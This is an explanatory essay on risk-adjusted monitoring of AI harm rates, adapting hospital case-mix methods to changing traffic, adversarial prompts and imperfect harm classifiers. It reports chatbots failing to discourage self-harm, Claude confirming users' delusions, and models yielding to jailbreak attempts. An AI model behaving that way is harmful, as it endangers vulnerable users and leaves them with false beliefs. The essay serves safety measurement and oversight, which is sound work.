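# Risk-adjusted monitoring of AI harm rates when the mix of traffic changes

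## Why a harm rate can rise when the system has not changed

Risk-adjusted monitoring is a way to judge whether a service has become more dangerous when the people it serves keep changing. Hospitals use it to track deaths when patients arrive sicker in some years than in others. An AI developer who sees the count of harmful outputs rise can use the same method to judge whether the system is behaving worse or users are sending riskier requests. The two causes need different remedies, because withdrawing a new model does not stop users from sending risky requests.

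### From counts to rates

A harm rate is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of requests. Because harmful outputs are rare, it helps to state the rate per 100,000 requests, so that a rate of 5 means five harmful outputs in every 100,000 requests. The number of requests is the exposure, meaning the number of occasions on which a harm could have happened. A count of harmful outputs alone is a poor guide to a system's safety, because the count will double when traffic doubles if nothing else changes.

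In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that public tallies of AI incidents depend on how often systems do harm per use, how much people use them, and how readily people report the harm. They could measure use for self-driving cars because California's motor vehicle department records the miles that test cars drive. Few other AI systems have a public measure of use, though a developer can count requests in its own logs.

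A case study on chatbots and self-harm shows how much the exposure can change the reading of a count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, considered conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many of them the AI system encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. In one public database of news reports they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Their estimate of the true number went from 2.4 million conversations to 4 million, a factor of about 1.7. On those figures alone, chatbots were becoming more dangerous. But the number of conversations in which users sought such support went from about 4 million to 12 million, a factor of 3. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. (The paper prints this change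 upside down, as 3/1.7; the 0.55 beside it is roughly 1.7 divided by 3.)

Nobody publishes these counts, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated them. They started with the estimated weekly US users of all chatbots, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied this by 0.15 percent, OpenAI's figure for the share of its weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Then they applied the share of poor responses from OpenAI's published tests: about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. The 60 percent for 2024 is therefore an assumption rather than a finding, and the improvement in 2025 is based on OpenAI's account of its own models, extended to every other company's. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they let the estimates vary within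 plausible bounds, 58.6 percent of the weight fell on "Mitigating" (more exposure, less harm per exposure), 9.8 percent on "Escalating", and the rest on no classification.

Even if the estimates are right, dividing by exposure corrects only for volume. The calculation holds the 0.15 percent constant over two years and treats a conversation with a teenager like one with an adult. If conversations became riskier or safer, that would also change the rate.

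### The same system with different traffic

Suppose an AI assistant receives 10 million requests a week. The requests can be divided into strata, which are groups that share some characteristic relevant to risk. The strata here are routine requests in English, routine requests in other languages, and adversarial prompts, which people write to make the system produce output it should refuse. The traffic mix is the share of requests in each stratum. Between an earlier week and a later one, the mix changes but the harm rate within each stratum does not.

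| Stratum | Harms per 100,000 requests, both weeks | Earlier week: share of traffic | Earlier week: harms | Later week: share of traffic | Later week: harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, English | 2 | 80% | 160 | 70% | 140 |
| Routine, other languages | 6 | 19% | 114 | 28% | 168 |
| Adversarial prompts | 200 | 1% | 200 | 2% | 400 |
| All requests | | 100% | 474 | 100% | 708 |

The crude rate, meaning the harm rate with no adjustment for the kinds of request, rises 49 percent, from 4.74 to 7.08 per 100,000, even though the system treats every kind of request just as it did before. The rise is too large to be chance if harms occur independently of one another, because a weekly count of 474 would then typically vary by about 20, and this one rose by 234. Harms from adversarial prompts rose by 200, although these prompts grew by only one percentage point of traffic. Harms from requests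 in other languages rose by 54, and harms from English requests fell by 20.

To separate the effect of the system from the effect of its traffic, the developer first chooses a reference period, an earlier time whose harm rates define acceptable performance. What counts as acceptable is the developer's decision, because the arithmetic cannot show that 4.74 is a safe number. The developer then calculates the expected count, which is the number of harms the later week's requests would have produced at the reference rates. The 7 million English requests, at 2 harms per 100,000, give 140. Other languages give 168 and adversarial prompts give 400, for a total of 708. The system produced 708 harms, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.00 and there is no sign that the system got worse.

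If the mix had stayed at 80, 19 and 1 percent and the count had still been 708, the expected count would have been 474 and the ratio 1.49. A dashboard that showed only the crude rate would look the same in both cases.

The crude rate can also stay the same when the system has become worse. If adversarial prompts fall to 0.5 percent of traffic and routine English rises to 80.5 percent, we would expect 375 harms that week at reference rates. But if the harm rate in every stratum has meanwhile risen by about 26 percent, there will be 474 harms, and the crude rate will stay at 4.74. Missing a real decline is arguably more dangerous than a false alarm, because people have no reason to investigate a rate that has not changed.

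A ratio of 1.00 is evidence only about whether the system itself has changed. The later week still contained 234 more harmful outputs than the earlier one, and a developer may well want to do something about the attackers.

### Why hospitals met the problem first

*100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* (Iezzoni, 1996) recounts a dispute in the 1860s over what British hospital statistics meant. Florence Nightingale had published a table that gave the 1861 mortality of 24 London hospitals as 90.84 percent. William Farr, who compiled statistics for the Registrar-General, had calculated that figure by dividing the whole year's deaths by the number of patients in the hospitals on a single day, 8 April. When all the year's inpatients were used as the denominator, mortality in the general wards of 14 London hospitals was 9.7 percent. John Bristowe, a London physician, mocked Farr's method by applying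 it to recoveries, which gave recovery rates of around 900 percent.

Farr had a better defense than this suggests. Patients stayed 39 days on average at St Thomas's in London and 27 days at two Dublin hospitals, and a longer stay leaves more time for a patient to die in the hospital. A version of his point applies to AI, since a conversation of a hundred exchanges offers more opportunities for harm than a single question. If conversations are growing longer, a developer who measures harm per conversation will get a different trend from one who measures it per request.

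Farr's critics had a second complaint, which a better denominator would not have resolved. Many provincial hospitals refused dying patients and those with tuberculosis or fevers, while the London hospitals took everyone. An anonymous reviewer objected to any comparison between the "apple-cheeked farm-laborers" of a country hospital and the sickly workmen of Soho. Hospitals now call this difference case mix, and it can also change over time within one hospital. *From Sick Bed to Death Bed?*, a history of the Binnengasthuis hospital in Amsterdam, reports that the yearly share of patients who died varied between just above 10 percent and almost 15 percent over the second half of the nineteenth century. These changes usually followed changes in the health of the city's population.

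The argument returned in the United States in the 1980s and after, when a federal agency published individual hospitals' death rates among Medicare patients, and New York and Pennsylvania reported deaths after coronary bypass surgery for each hospital and physician. Deaths were easy to count, and doctors had strong reasons to insist on a fair comparison. AI developers can use the methods that resulted by matching the terms as follows.

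| Hospital | AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Patient | Request |
| Death | Harmful output |
| Surgeon | Model version |
| Case mix | Traffic mix |
| Standardized mortality ratio (deaths observed over deaths expected) | Observed-to-expected ratio |

The analogy with surgery fits badly in some respects, because attackers pick their target and look for another gap when a developer closes one, whereas patients do not choose the operation their surgeon is most likely to get wrong. The risk that an adversarial prompt carries therefore depends partly on the system it was written for, which is a problem for a method that treats risk as a property of the request. Attackers also "declare nothing", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, and their failed attempts go unreported. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable under Mengesha and colleagues' framework. A developer's logs do contain the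 failed attempts, but these are not labelled as attacks.

Another difference from surgeons is that a company can replace a model overnight for every user at once, while a surgeon's skill mostly changes over years. In figures that Mengesha and colleagues took from OpenAI, the share of responses to users in distress that were poor dropped from 60 to 20 percent in the month GPT-5 came out. Developers therefore measure misbehavior separately for each release. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, for example, covers four GPT-5-series deployments. A known release date helps somewhat, because the developer then knows when to look for a jump.

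Deciding whether an output is harmful also takes more judgment than recording a death. At 10 million requests a week, only a harm classifier, an automated grader that labels outputs harmful or not, can make that judgment often enough. The numerator of the harm rate therefore comes from a model that can make mistakes.

### A measured rise without a settled cause

This matters in practice because there is decent evidence that AI traffic changes. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of about a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models in return for free access. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts from April 2023 to May 2024, using a score that falls toward 0 as two bodies of text grow less alike. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and only 0.05 between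 places such as California and Tokyo. They restricted the data to English, so the result does not cover shifts between languages, and a change in wording or subject does not necessarily change the risk. OpenAI also expects that usage has changed since WildChat, and that these older chats may not show the failure rates of current traffic.

Anthropic has published a case in which something harmful seemed to become more common. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that the conversation could leave a user with false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Their main data are 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, which a Claude model graded for severity. The most common severe form, which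 includes Claude confirming a delusion, appeared in 76 of every 100,000 conversations.

The paper puts the rate of moderate or severe potential at about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle (a chart in Anthropic's own summary shows nearer 9.5) and under 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of conversations. If five percent of all traffic moved from software development to relationships and lifestyle, the crude rate would rise by at least a third of a percentage point, even with no change in Claude.

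One week of data cannot show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. Sharma and colleagues therefore also graded conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They graded 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with nearly equal numbers from every month except the last. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more frequent over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise took several months, whereas a new model would be expected to cause a sudden jump, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the releases cannot fully explain it.

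Anthropic's summary says "we can't pinpoint why" the rate rose, and the researchers acknowledge that the cause may be a change in who gives feedback. They suggest one way the rate could rise with no change in the number of harmful conversations. Suppose 1,000 ratings a month include 50 disempowering conversations and 300 complaints about basic failures. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the same 50 conversations become 6.25 percent of 800 ratings, up from 5 percent. The published monthly figures are consistent with this explanation, since thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3 percent of the sample in October 2024 to 16.4 percent in November 2025. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

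Sharma and colleagues adjusted only partly for topic. The six riskiest topics all gained share over the period while software development lost it, and that shift alone would push up a crude rate. The researchers found that rates also rose within those six topics, so the shift cannot explain the whole rise the way it does in the simplest version of the three-stratum example. But their trend analysis doesn't include an overall rate with the topic mix held fixed, so we can't tell how much of the rise the shift accounts for. The analysis also doesn't adjust for who chose to leave a rating.

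A rise within a topic does not show that Claude changed either, because a topic is a coarse stratum that groups conversations with different levels of risk. Signs of user vulnerability, such as acute distress or isolation, increased markedly in the same data, and a question about a relationship is riskier from someone in crisis than from someone who is merely curious. Some of the grading criteria also describe the user's conduct more than Claude's. For example, one marker of the severe level is a user who "systematically outsources moral judgment". A change in users can therefore raise the harm count directly, and adjusting for topic will not remove that increase.

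## Deciding what to adjust for, and whether attacks belong on the list

Suppose Anthropic could show that its users had become more vulnerable and that Claude had not changed. That would explain the rise in disempowerment potential, but more conversations would still be going badly.

The observed-to-expected ratio shows whether the system behaves worse than it used to on requests of the same kind. A developer who wants to know whether more harm is reaching people needs a chart of the unadjusted number of harmful outputs, or the number per user. Adjustment can hide an increase in harm that comes from a change in traffic, and someone who receives a dangerous answer is no better off if requests like theirs have become more common.

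It helps to write down the question before drawing the chart. Mengesha and colleagues use a template with four slots: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. "Among adversarial prompts sent to the assistant, how many drew a harmful output each week?" is about the system, whereas "Among people who use the assistant, how many received a harmful output each week?" is about the public. Mengesha and colleagues also warn that if a question is too specific, many incidents will nearly match it but few will match it fully. Adjustment has the same problem when a developer divides traffic into so many strata that most contain no harms.

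### Rules for choosing a characteristic

The National Quality Forum, a US organization that endorses measures of health care quality, convened an expert panel on what hospitals' scores should adjust for. The National Quality Forum's *Risk Adjustment for Socioeconomic Status or Other Sociodemographic Factors* (2014) lists the panel's guidelines, and four rules for AI follow from them:

1. The characteristic is fixed before the system responds.
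2. It predicts harm.
3. The developer can measure it the same way over time.
4. It does not result from the system's own weakness.

The guidelines record what a clinical panel agreed on, and only the analogy between patients and requests carries them over to AI.

The panel's test for the first rule is whether the characteristic would have been the same if a different hospital had treated the patient. For AI, we can ask whether it would have been the same if a different model version had received the request. The language of an opening message passes this test, but the length of the response does not.

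For the second rule, the panel wants both a reason to expect a connection and data that show one. The connection is very strong in adult heart surgery. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, estimated the risk of death within 30 days at 2.5 percent for the lowest-risk patients of one British center and 86 percent for the highest-risk. But they also describe earlier work on children's heart surgery in which no recorded characteristic had a significant effect, so the team used an unadjusted chart. A characteristic is also worth including only if its share of traffic varies. If exactly 19 percent of requests are in other languages every week, adjusting for language will not change the ratio.

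The third rule covers risk ratings that drift unintentionally as well as ones inflated on purpose. Surgeons use the Parsonnet score to rate a patient's risk before a heart operation. It leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries, although both matter. Steiner and colleagues explain that these depend on the surgeon's judgment, so a surgeon could inflate them, knowingly or not, and always seem to do better than predicted. A developer who rates the risk of its own traffic could inflate its ratings in the same way, even if nobody relabels requests on purpose.

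The fourth rule is the hardest to apply. Nobody should adjust a hospital's infection rate for how often its staff wash their hands, because handwashing is part of how a good hospital prevents infections. Language is less clear-cut. In the three-stratum example, requests in languages other than English produced 6 harms per 100,000, compared with 2 for requests in English. The user chose the language, but the developer may well be responsible for the threefold gap, and adjusting for language treats it as normal. The National Quality Forum panel points out that "expected" is a statistical term for the typical outcome and does not mean that the outcome is morally acceptable, but a manager who reads "as expected" on a dashboard may not see the distinction.

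| Characteristic | Fixed before the response? | Predicts harm? | Measured the same way over time? | Free of the system's own weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the opening message | Yes | Needs checking | Yes, with an unchanged language detector | Mostly, but the gap between languages may not be |
| Topic of the opening message | Yes | Yes, in Anthropic's data | Only with an unchanged topic labeller | Mostly |
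| Topic of the fifth message | No | Probably | Only with an unchanged topic labeller | No |
| Length of the response | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Adversarial prompt | Yes, if the label ignores the response | Yes, almost by definition | Doubtful | Disputed |

### Later turns of a conversation

The system's earlier replies help shape a user's later messages, even when those messages look like fresh requests. Suppose 100,000 conversations a week open with an everyday question about health. Under the reference version, 1,000 of them reach a third message in which the user describes a dangerous plan. Five percent of those get a harmful output, which makes 50 harms, and the other 99,000 conversations produce 10 more. A new version is more agreeable in its first replies, and 2,000 conversations now reach the dangerous third message. The harm rate at that point is still 5 percent, so total harms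 rise from 60 to 110.

If the developer measures risk at the opening message, the expected count is 60 and the ratio is 1.83. Adjusting for the risk of the third message instead raises the expected count to 110 and lowers the ratio to 1.00. That adjustment is a mistake because it makes allowance for riskier requests that the new version itself encouraged. Hospitals avoid the same mistake by not adjusting for complications that arise after treatment begins.

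The developer should therefore estimate risk from what it knew when the conversation opened. When conversations are long, counting each one once is also safer, because a system that draws users into longer exchanges would otherwise raise its own expected count of harms. With only this opening information, the developer will miss users who start with ordinary requests and attack later, so the resulting harms will be included in the baseline for ordinary conversations. The baseline still works if the share of such users is steady, which the developer would have to check.

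Handovers cause a related difficulty. In the data that Steiner and colleagues analyzed, trainee surgeons had a mortality rate of 2.5 percent, while the center's overall rate was 6.6 percent. Trainees received the easier cases, which a risk score taken before the operation can correct for. But when an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. The score can't correct for that transfer. Similarly, if an AI product passed conversations to a different model once they turned dangerous, the first model would look safer than it is unless the developer counted each conversation under the model that began it.

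### The dispute over attacks

In the three-stratum example, adversarial prompts began at 1 percent of traffic, or 100,000 a week, and produced 200 harms. If their share doubles to 2 percent, while routine English falls to 79 percent and other languages stay at 19, harms from adversarial prompts rise to 400 and the weekly total rises from 474 to 672. If the developer adjusts fully for attacks, the expected count is also 672, so the ratio of observed to expected harms is 1.00 and doesn't reflect the extra 200 harms.

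There is a good argument for adjusting for attacks, at least on a chart meant to judge the system, because a developer doesn't control who attacks it. A popular post or one determined person with a script could double the number of attacks in a week, and without adjustment the developer might withdraw a model that was no worse than the one before it.

The argument against adjusting for attacks is that attackers go where attacks succeed, so their share of traffic partly measures the weakness that the chart is meant to detect. An adjusted chart can still catch that weakness if it raises the rate of harm per attempt, but the rate doesn't always rise. Suppose a new release is 50 percent more likely to give way to any given attack. Practised attackers, who send 100,000 prompts a week, now succeed 300 times instead of 200. As news of this spreads, less skilled newcomers send another 100,000 prompts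 and succeed 100 times. The stratum now has 400 harms from 200,000 prompts, or 200 per 100,000, which is the reference rate. The ratio is therefore 1.00, even though the system has become weaker against everyone.

However, a higher attack share does not always mean the system is weaker. When the system refuses a prompt, the attacker may rephrase it and try again ten times, so a system that refuses more reliably can receive more adversarial prompts per attacker. The share is worth monitoring, but it should not be used to judge how well the system resists attacks.

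Much of the disagreement depends on what the developer has promised. Developers increasingly justify a release with a safety argument, which explains why the system is safe enough to deploy and usually includes a claim that it withstands attack. If the developer claims that no more than 200 in 100,000 attempts succeed, a doubling of attempts doesn't violate the claim, and adjustment is fair. But if the developer promised to keep harmful outputs below 500 a week, the week with 672 violates that promise, no matter who sent the prompts. A developer who claims only that the system is "robust" can pick whichever interpretation looks better.

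The classification scheme from Mengesha and colleagues shows how easily a label can pass over the difference. On its basic grid, rising exposure with unchanged harm per exposure counts as "Mitigating", a category they read as a sign that safeguards are working. The attack wave fits that description exactly, although harms from attacks have doubled. (When they allow for uncertainty, flat trends count as unclassifiable instead.)

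### How American hospitals argued over poverty

A similar dispute has arisen over hospital payments. Since October 2012 Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, has cut payments to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. Medicare adjusted the expected rate for patients' illnesses but not for their poverty. In the first year, 44 percent of safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients, faced high penalties, compared with 30 percent of other hospitals, according to the study quoted in ICD10monitor's *Changes in Readmission Adjustment Factors*.

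Poor patients may return to the hospital more often because they cannot afford medicine or have nobody at home to help, or because the hospitals that treat them give worse care. The Society of General Internal Medicine's statement *Social Risk and Equity in Medicare's Mandatory Value Based Payment Programs* (2021) points out that the early studies could not distinguish these causes.

Until 2014 the National Quality Forum told measure developers to leave income and race out of their risk models and to report results separately by group. Its panel then recommended adjustment wherever both reasoning and data linked a social factor to the outcome. Supporters said a clinic with mostly poor patients had to do more to match the results of a wealthy one. *Sociodemographic Risk Adjustment* (2014) reports that critics thought adjustment would hide real disparities and let providers "off the hook".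 These positions partly followed interests. The American Hospital Association, whose members were being scored, supported the change in a letter reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AHA supports NQF's proposed quality measure recommendations*, while the purchasers of care on the panel's side of the consultation remained uneasy.

Both camps feared that poor patients would end up with worse care. Most of the panel thought the greater danger was that hospitals would avoid such patients to protect their scores. The panel cited a study of public reports on death rates among heart surgeons' patients. Those reports did not adjust for race, and after their release minority patients had less access to bypass surgery. The panel found no evidence for or against the fear that adjustment would weaken the motive to improve.

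Few measures changed in practice. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Adjusting for social risk factors in performance measures feasible* reports that the Forum tried the policy on 303 candidate measures from 2015 to 2017, found a conceptual basis for social adjustment in 65, and endorsed 17 of those. Congress took a different approach in 2016. Starting in fiscal year 2019, Medicare sorted hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who also qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, and compared each hospital with the median of its group.

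McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty*, applied both rules to the same 3,173 hospitals and the same three years of readmissions for four conditions. The share of hospitals with a penalty fell from 79.07 to 75.04 percent overall, and from 91.64 to 77.60 percent in the group with the most poor patients. Only the rule differed, so the whole change came from a decision about what to compare and not from any change in care.

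Better data did not settle the argument, and both sides were probably partly right. ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, found in *Social Risk Factors and Performance Under Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Programs* that poor patients had higher odds of readmission than other patients within the same hospital, so the hospital could not be the whole explanation. But it also found a separate hospital effect, which could reflect poorer care, scarcer resources or unmeasured differences between patients.

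Four years later, ASPE's *Social Risk Factors and Performance in Medicare's Value-Based Purchasing Program* (2020) recommended against adjusting outcome measures for social risk. It called for better adjustment for physical and cognitive impairment, whose absence from the models may have exaggerated the effect of poverty. It also recommended dropping the peer groups once hospitals with many poor patients had other support. The peer groups had not been dropped by August 2026, when the Medicare agency's guidance, CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, still listed a peer group among the figures that each hospital receives.

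For AI, language is the closest counterpart to poverty. Without adjustment, a developer could improve its score by withdrawing from languages in which its system does badly, but adjustment may leave users of those languages stuck with a lower standard. Attacks differ from poverty in ways that mostly favor the critics of adjustment, since attackers seek out the systems that handle attacks worst, while poor patients do not seek out the hospital that treats them worst. The panel's concern that hospitals would turn people away also matters little when the people are attackers. It matters somewhat for security researchers and novelists, whom a nervous developer might shut out along with the attackers.

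ASPE suggests that adjustment is more appropriate where differences in outcomes come mainly from patients and less appropriate where the provider mostly controls the outcome. With attacks, outsiders largely determine how many attempts arrive, while the developer largely determines how many succeed. That suggests adjusting for the number of attempts but holding the success rate per attempt to a fixed standard.

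### Keeping attacks in view

The panel and ASPE disagreed about the adjusted score, but both wanted results reported separately for poor patients. A developer can do the same for attacks by charting the adversarial stratum separately, next to the adjusted and unadjusted charts, and reporting the attack share with them. The table applies these measures to the running example.

| Situation | Observed-to-expected ratio | Harmful outputs per week | Harms per 100,000 adversarial prompts | Adversarial share |
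|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference week | 1.00 | 474 | 200 | 1% |
| Twice the attacks, same system | 1.00 | 672 | 200 | 2% |
| Same attacks, each twice as likely to succeed | 1.42 | 674 | 400 | 1% |
| Weaker system that draws in newcomers | 1.00 | 672 | 200 | 2% |

The weekly count is almost the same in the last three rows. The ratio and the adversarial harm rate show which system is the one where attacks succeed twice as often, and the attack share shows which row has the wave of attempts. But a harmless system change and a harmful one can still look identical, as in the second and fourth rows, which agree in every column. To tell them apart, the developer has to run the same recorded attacks on the old and new versions and compare the responses, a procedure known as replay.

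A separate chart for attacks also reveals smaller changes. A 20 percent rise in the adversarial harm rate would add 40 harms a week. That could be chance in a weekly total of 474, but it is much harder to dismiss in the stratum's own count of 200, which typically varies by about 14. However, another chart can raise more false alarms, and in a deployment a hundredth of the size, the stratum would produce two harms a week, too few to show much. The National Quality Forum panel gives a similar warning about small groups of patients. It also advises against excluding high-risk cases from a measure, which is a reason to keep adversarial prompts in the main adjusted chart as well.

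### Labelling attacks and counting them

All these charts need a label for adversarial prompts, and the label must not depend on the response. Suppose reviewers read suspicious conversations and mark a request as adversarial mainly when the answer was harmful. In the reference period they mark 250 requests a week, of which 200, or 80 percent, drew a harmful output. A new version then produces harmful outputs twice as often in response to the same 100,000 attempts. The reviewers mark 500 requests, 400 of them with harmful outputs. The expected count for the stratum is 80 percent of 500, or 400, so the ratio of observed to expected is 1.00. The developer wrongly concludes that attacks have doubled.

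Using refusals to identify attacks fails in the opposite direction. A weaker system refuses less, so the attack share seems to fall, and harms from the attacks it no longer refuses are counted in the routine strata. The safe course is to label from the user's text alone, with a fixed labeller, although what counts as an attack can still shift.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) separates jailbreak attempts (attempts to get around a system's refusals) from successes in this way. A conversation counts as an attempt if an automated score classes the user's text as toxic, meaning abusive or offensive. The response is used only to determine whether the attempt succeeded, so the count of attempts is not circular. But toxicity is a crude stand-in for attack, because many abusive messages aren't attacks and a carefully written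 attack may be polite.

The study pooled public chat logs, including some from communities devoted to jailbreaking, and found that most conversations were not attacks. The researchers read a sample from three of the collections and found mostly general-knowledge questions and people testing what the system could do. They suspected that some of the testing was preparation for a later attack. Including such probes in the adversarial stratum could raise the attack share considerably, and it would lower the stratum's harm rate, since probes rarely produce anything harmful.

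Public logs probably overstate the share of jailbreak attempts that a commercial product would see. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which describes a tool for finding such attempts in large collections of conversations, says they are typically more common on public research platforms than on commercial ones such as ChatGPT, because the public platforms are anonymous. Collections also differ from one another. *WildChat* (2024) reports a higher proportion of toxic messages in its own logs than in five other datasets, as measured by OpenAI's moderation tool.

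The 1 percent in the running example is therefore a round number chosen for the arithmetic, and the dispute over attacks matters less if the true share is much lower. At 0.1 percent, adversarial prompts would produce 20 harms a week. If those prompts doubled, they would add 20 more to a weekly total of about 300, which varies by about 17 from chance alone. A developer can estimate its own share by labelling a random sample of opening messages from its traffic, with the responses hidden from the person or model doing the labelling.

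## Measuring harm when the classifier errs more in some languages

The examples so far treat every label as correct. In practice, a classifier labels the outputs, and it misses some harmful ones and flags some harmless ones. If it makes these mistakes more often in some languages than in others, a change in the mix of languages will distort the measured harm rate.

The standard medical terms for the errors of a diagnostic test also apply to a harm classifier. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, so it equals 100 percent minus the specificity.

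### Why most flags are false alarms

A classifier with a specificity of 99.99 percent produces 10 false alarms in every 100,000 harmless outputs. If 2 outputs in 100,000 are harmful, false alarms will outnumber harms five to one, even if the classifier catches every harm.

Suppose the classifier is somewhat worse in other languages than in English. The table leaves out adversarial prompts and assumes the developer knows the language of each request, although language detectors make mistakes too.

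| Per 100,000 requests | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| True harms | 2 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99.99% | 99.95% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| All flags | 11.6 | 53.6 |

Harm is three times as common in other languages as in English, but flags are 4.6 times as common. If English falls from 80 to 70 percent of traffic, the flagged rate rises 21 percent, from 20.0 to 24.2 per 100,000, while the true harm rate rises 14 percent, from 2.8 to 3.2.

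Adjusting for language removes this distortion. If the developer calculates the expected count from each language's flagged rate in the reference period, the expected rate also rises to 24.2 and the observed-to-expected ratio stays at 1.00. The bigger problem is that the ratio barely rises when the system does get worse. If true harm doubles in every language while the mix stays at 80/20, flags rise only from 20.0 to 22.0, because 18 of the original 20 were false alarms, and the ratio is 1.10. If specificity in other languages instead falls from 99.95 to 99.93 percent, the ratio rises to 1.20 with no change in harm.

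Smaller increases in harm are hard to detect from the number of flags. At 10 million requests a week, a 20 percent rise in true harm adds 56 harmful outputs to the usual 280, which would be noticeable if someone could count them. But it adds only 40 flags to the usual 2,000, and chance typically moves a count of that size by about 45.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Call the true harm rate p. Flags come from harmful outputs that the classifier catches and from harmless outputs that it flags by mistake, so:

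flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Gathering the terms in p gives:

flagged rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for p then gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For other languages, the numerator is 53.6 − 50, or 3.6 per 100,000, and the denominator is 0.6 + 0.9995 − 1, or 0.5995. Dividing gives the true rate of 6 per 100,000.

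The correction works here only because we know the specificity exactly. It takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either greatly changes the result.

| Specificity the developer assumes | Corrected harms per 100,000 (true rate 6) |
|---|---|
| 99.94% | −11 |
| 99.95% | 6 |
| 99.96% | 23 |

An error in sensitivity does much less damage. If the developer assumes 50 percent instead of 60, the estimate is 7.2.

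Measuring specificity well enough would take a very large amount of human review. Reviewers would have to read about 190,000 harmless outputs in that language to estimate a false positive rate of 0.05 percent to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. Even then, the corrected rate could be anything from below zero to 23 per 100,000. Estimating the corrected rate to within 3 per 100,000 would require reading about 6 million harmless outputs.

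The correction is more useful where harm is common. Among adversarial prompts, at 200 harms per 100,000, the same error of 0.01 percentage points would change the estimate by about 17 per 100,000, or 8 percent.

### What tests in different languages have found

Several research teams have shown that classifiers' errors can differ a lot by language. But none of them sampled the ordinary traffic of a deployed product or tested enough harmless outputs to estimate the specificity that the correction needs.

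*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes gave up to 699 prompts per language to two open-weight models, which anyone can download. They instructed a third model to grade the responses, and people fluent in each language checked its labels. The model's labels differed from the human ones in 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu, 10.6 percent in Mandarin, 8.9 percent in Farsi, 8.3 percent in French, 6.7 percent in Korean, and 5 percent or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili (Swahili).

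These percentages probably overstate the disagreement about harm, because they seem to include disagreements about whether a response counted as a refusal. In French, the judge and the humans agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a response was acceptable. The Japanese team published full counts for 800 responses. The judge and the humans disagreed about refusal in 159 of them and about harm in 59.

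But all 59 of those were harmful responses that the judge had labeled acceptable. It caught 41 of 81 unacceptable responses from one model and 11 of 30 from the other, for an overall sensitivity of about 47 percent. It wrongly flagged none of the 689 acceptable responses, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.4 percent, or over 400 per 100,000, which is eight times the rate assumed for other languages in the worked example. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have biased their labels toward agreeing with it.

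*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models on hate speech in eleven languages. Guard models are language models trained to screen what users ask and what assistants answer. Each language had about 140 hateful statements that contained no slurs or open insults. The paper also tested the guard models on at least 418 harmless statements per language that resemble hate, such as a message that quotes an insult to condemn it. The table gives the results for the two larger guard models in five of the languages.

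| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most hate in Hindi written in Latin letters. A developer who checked only for false alarms would conclude that the models served people who write this way best. If more of these users joined, the flagged rate could fall while true harm rose.

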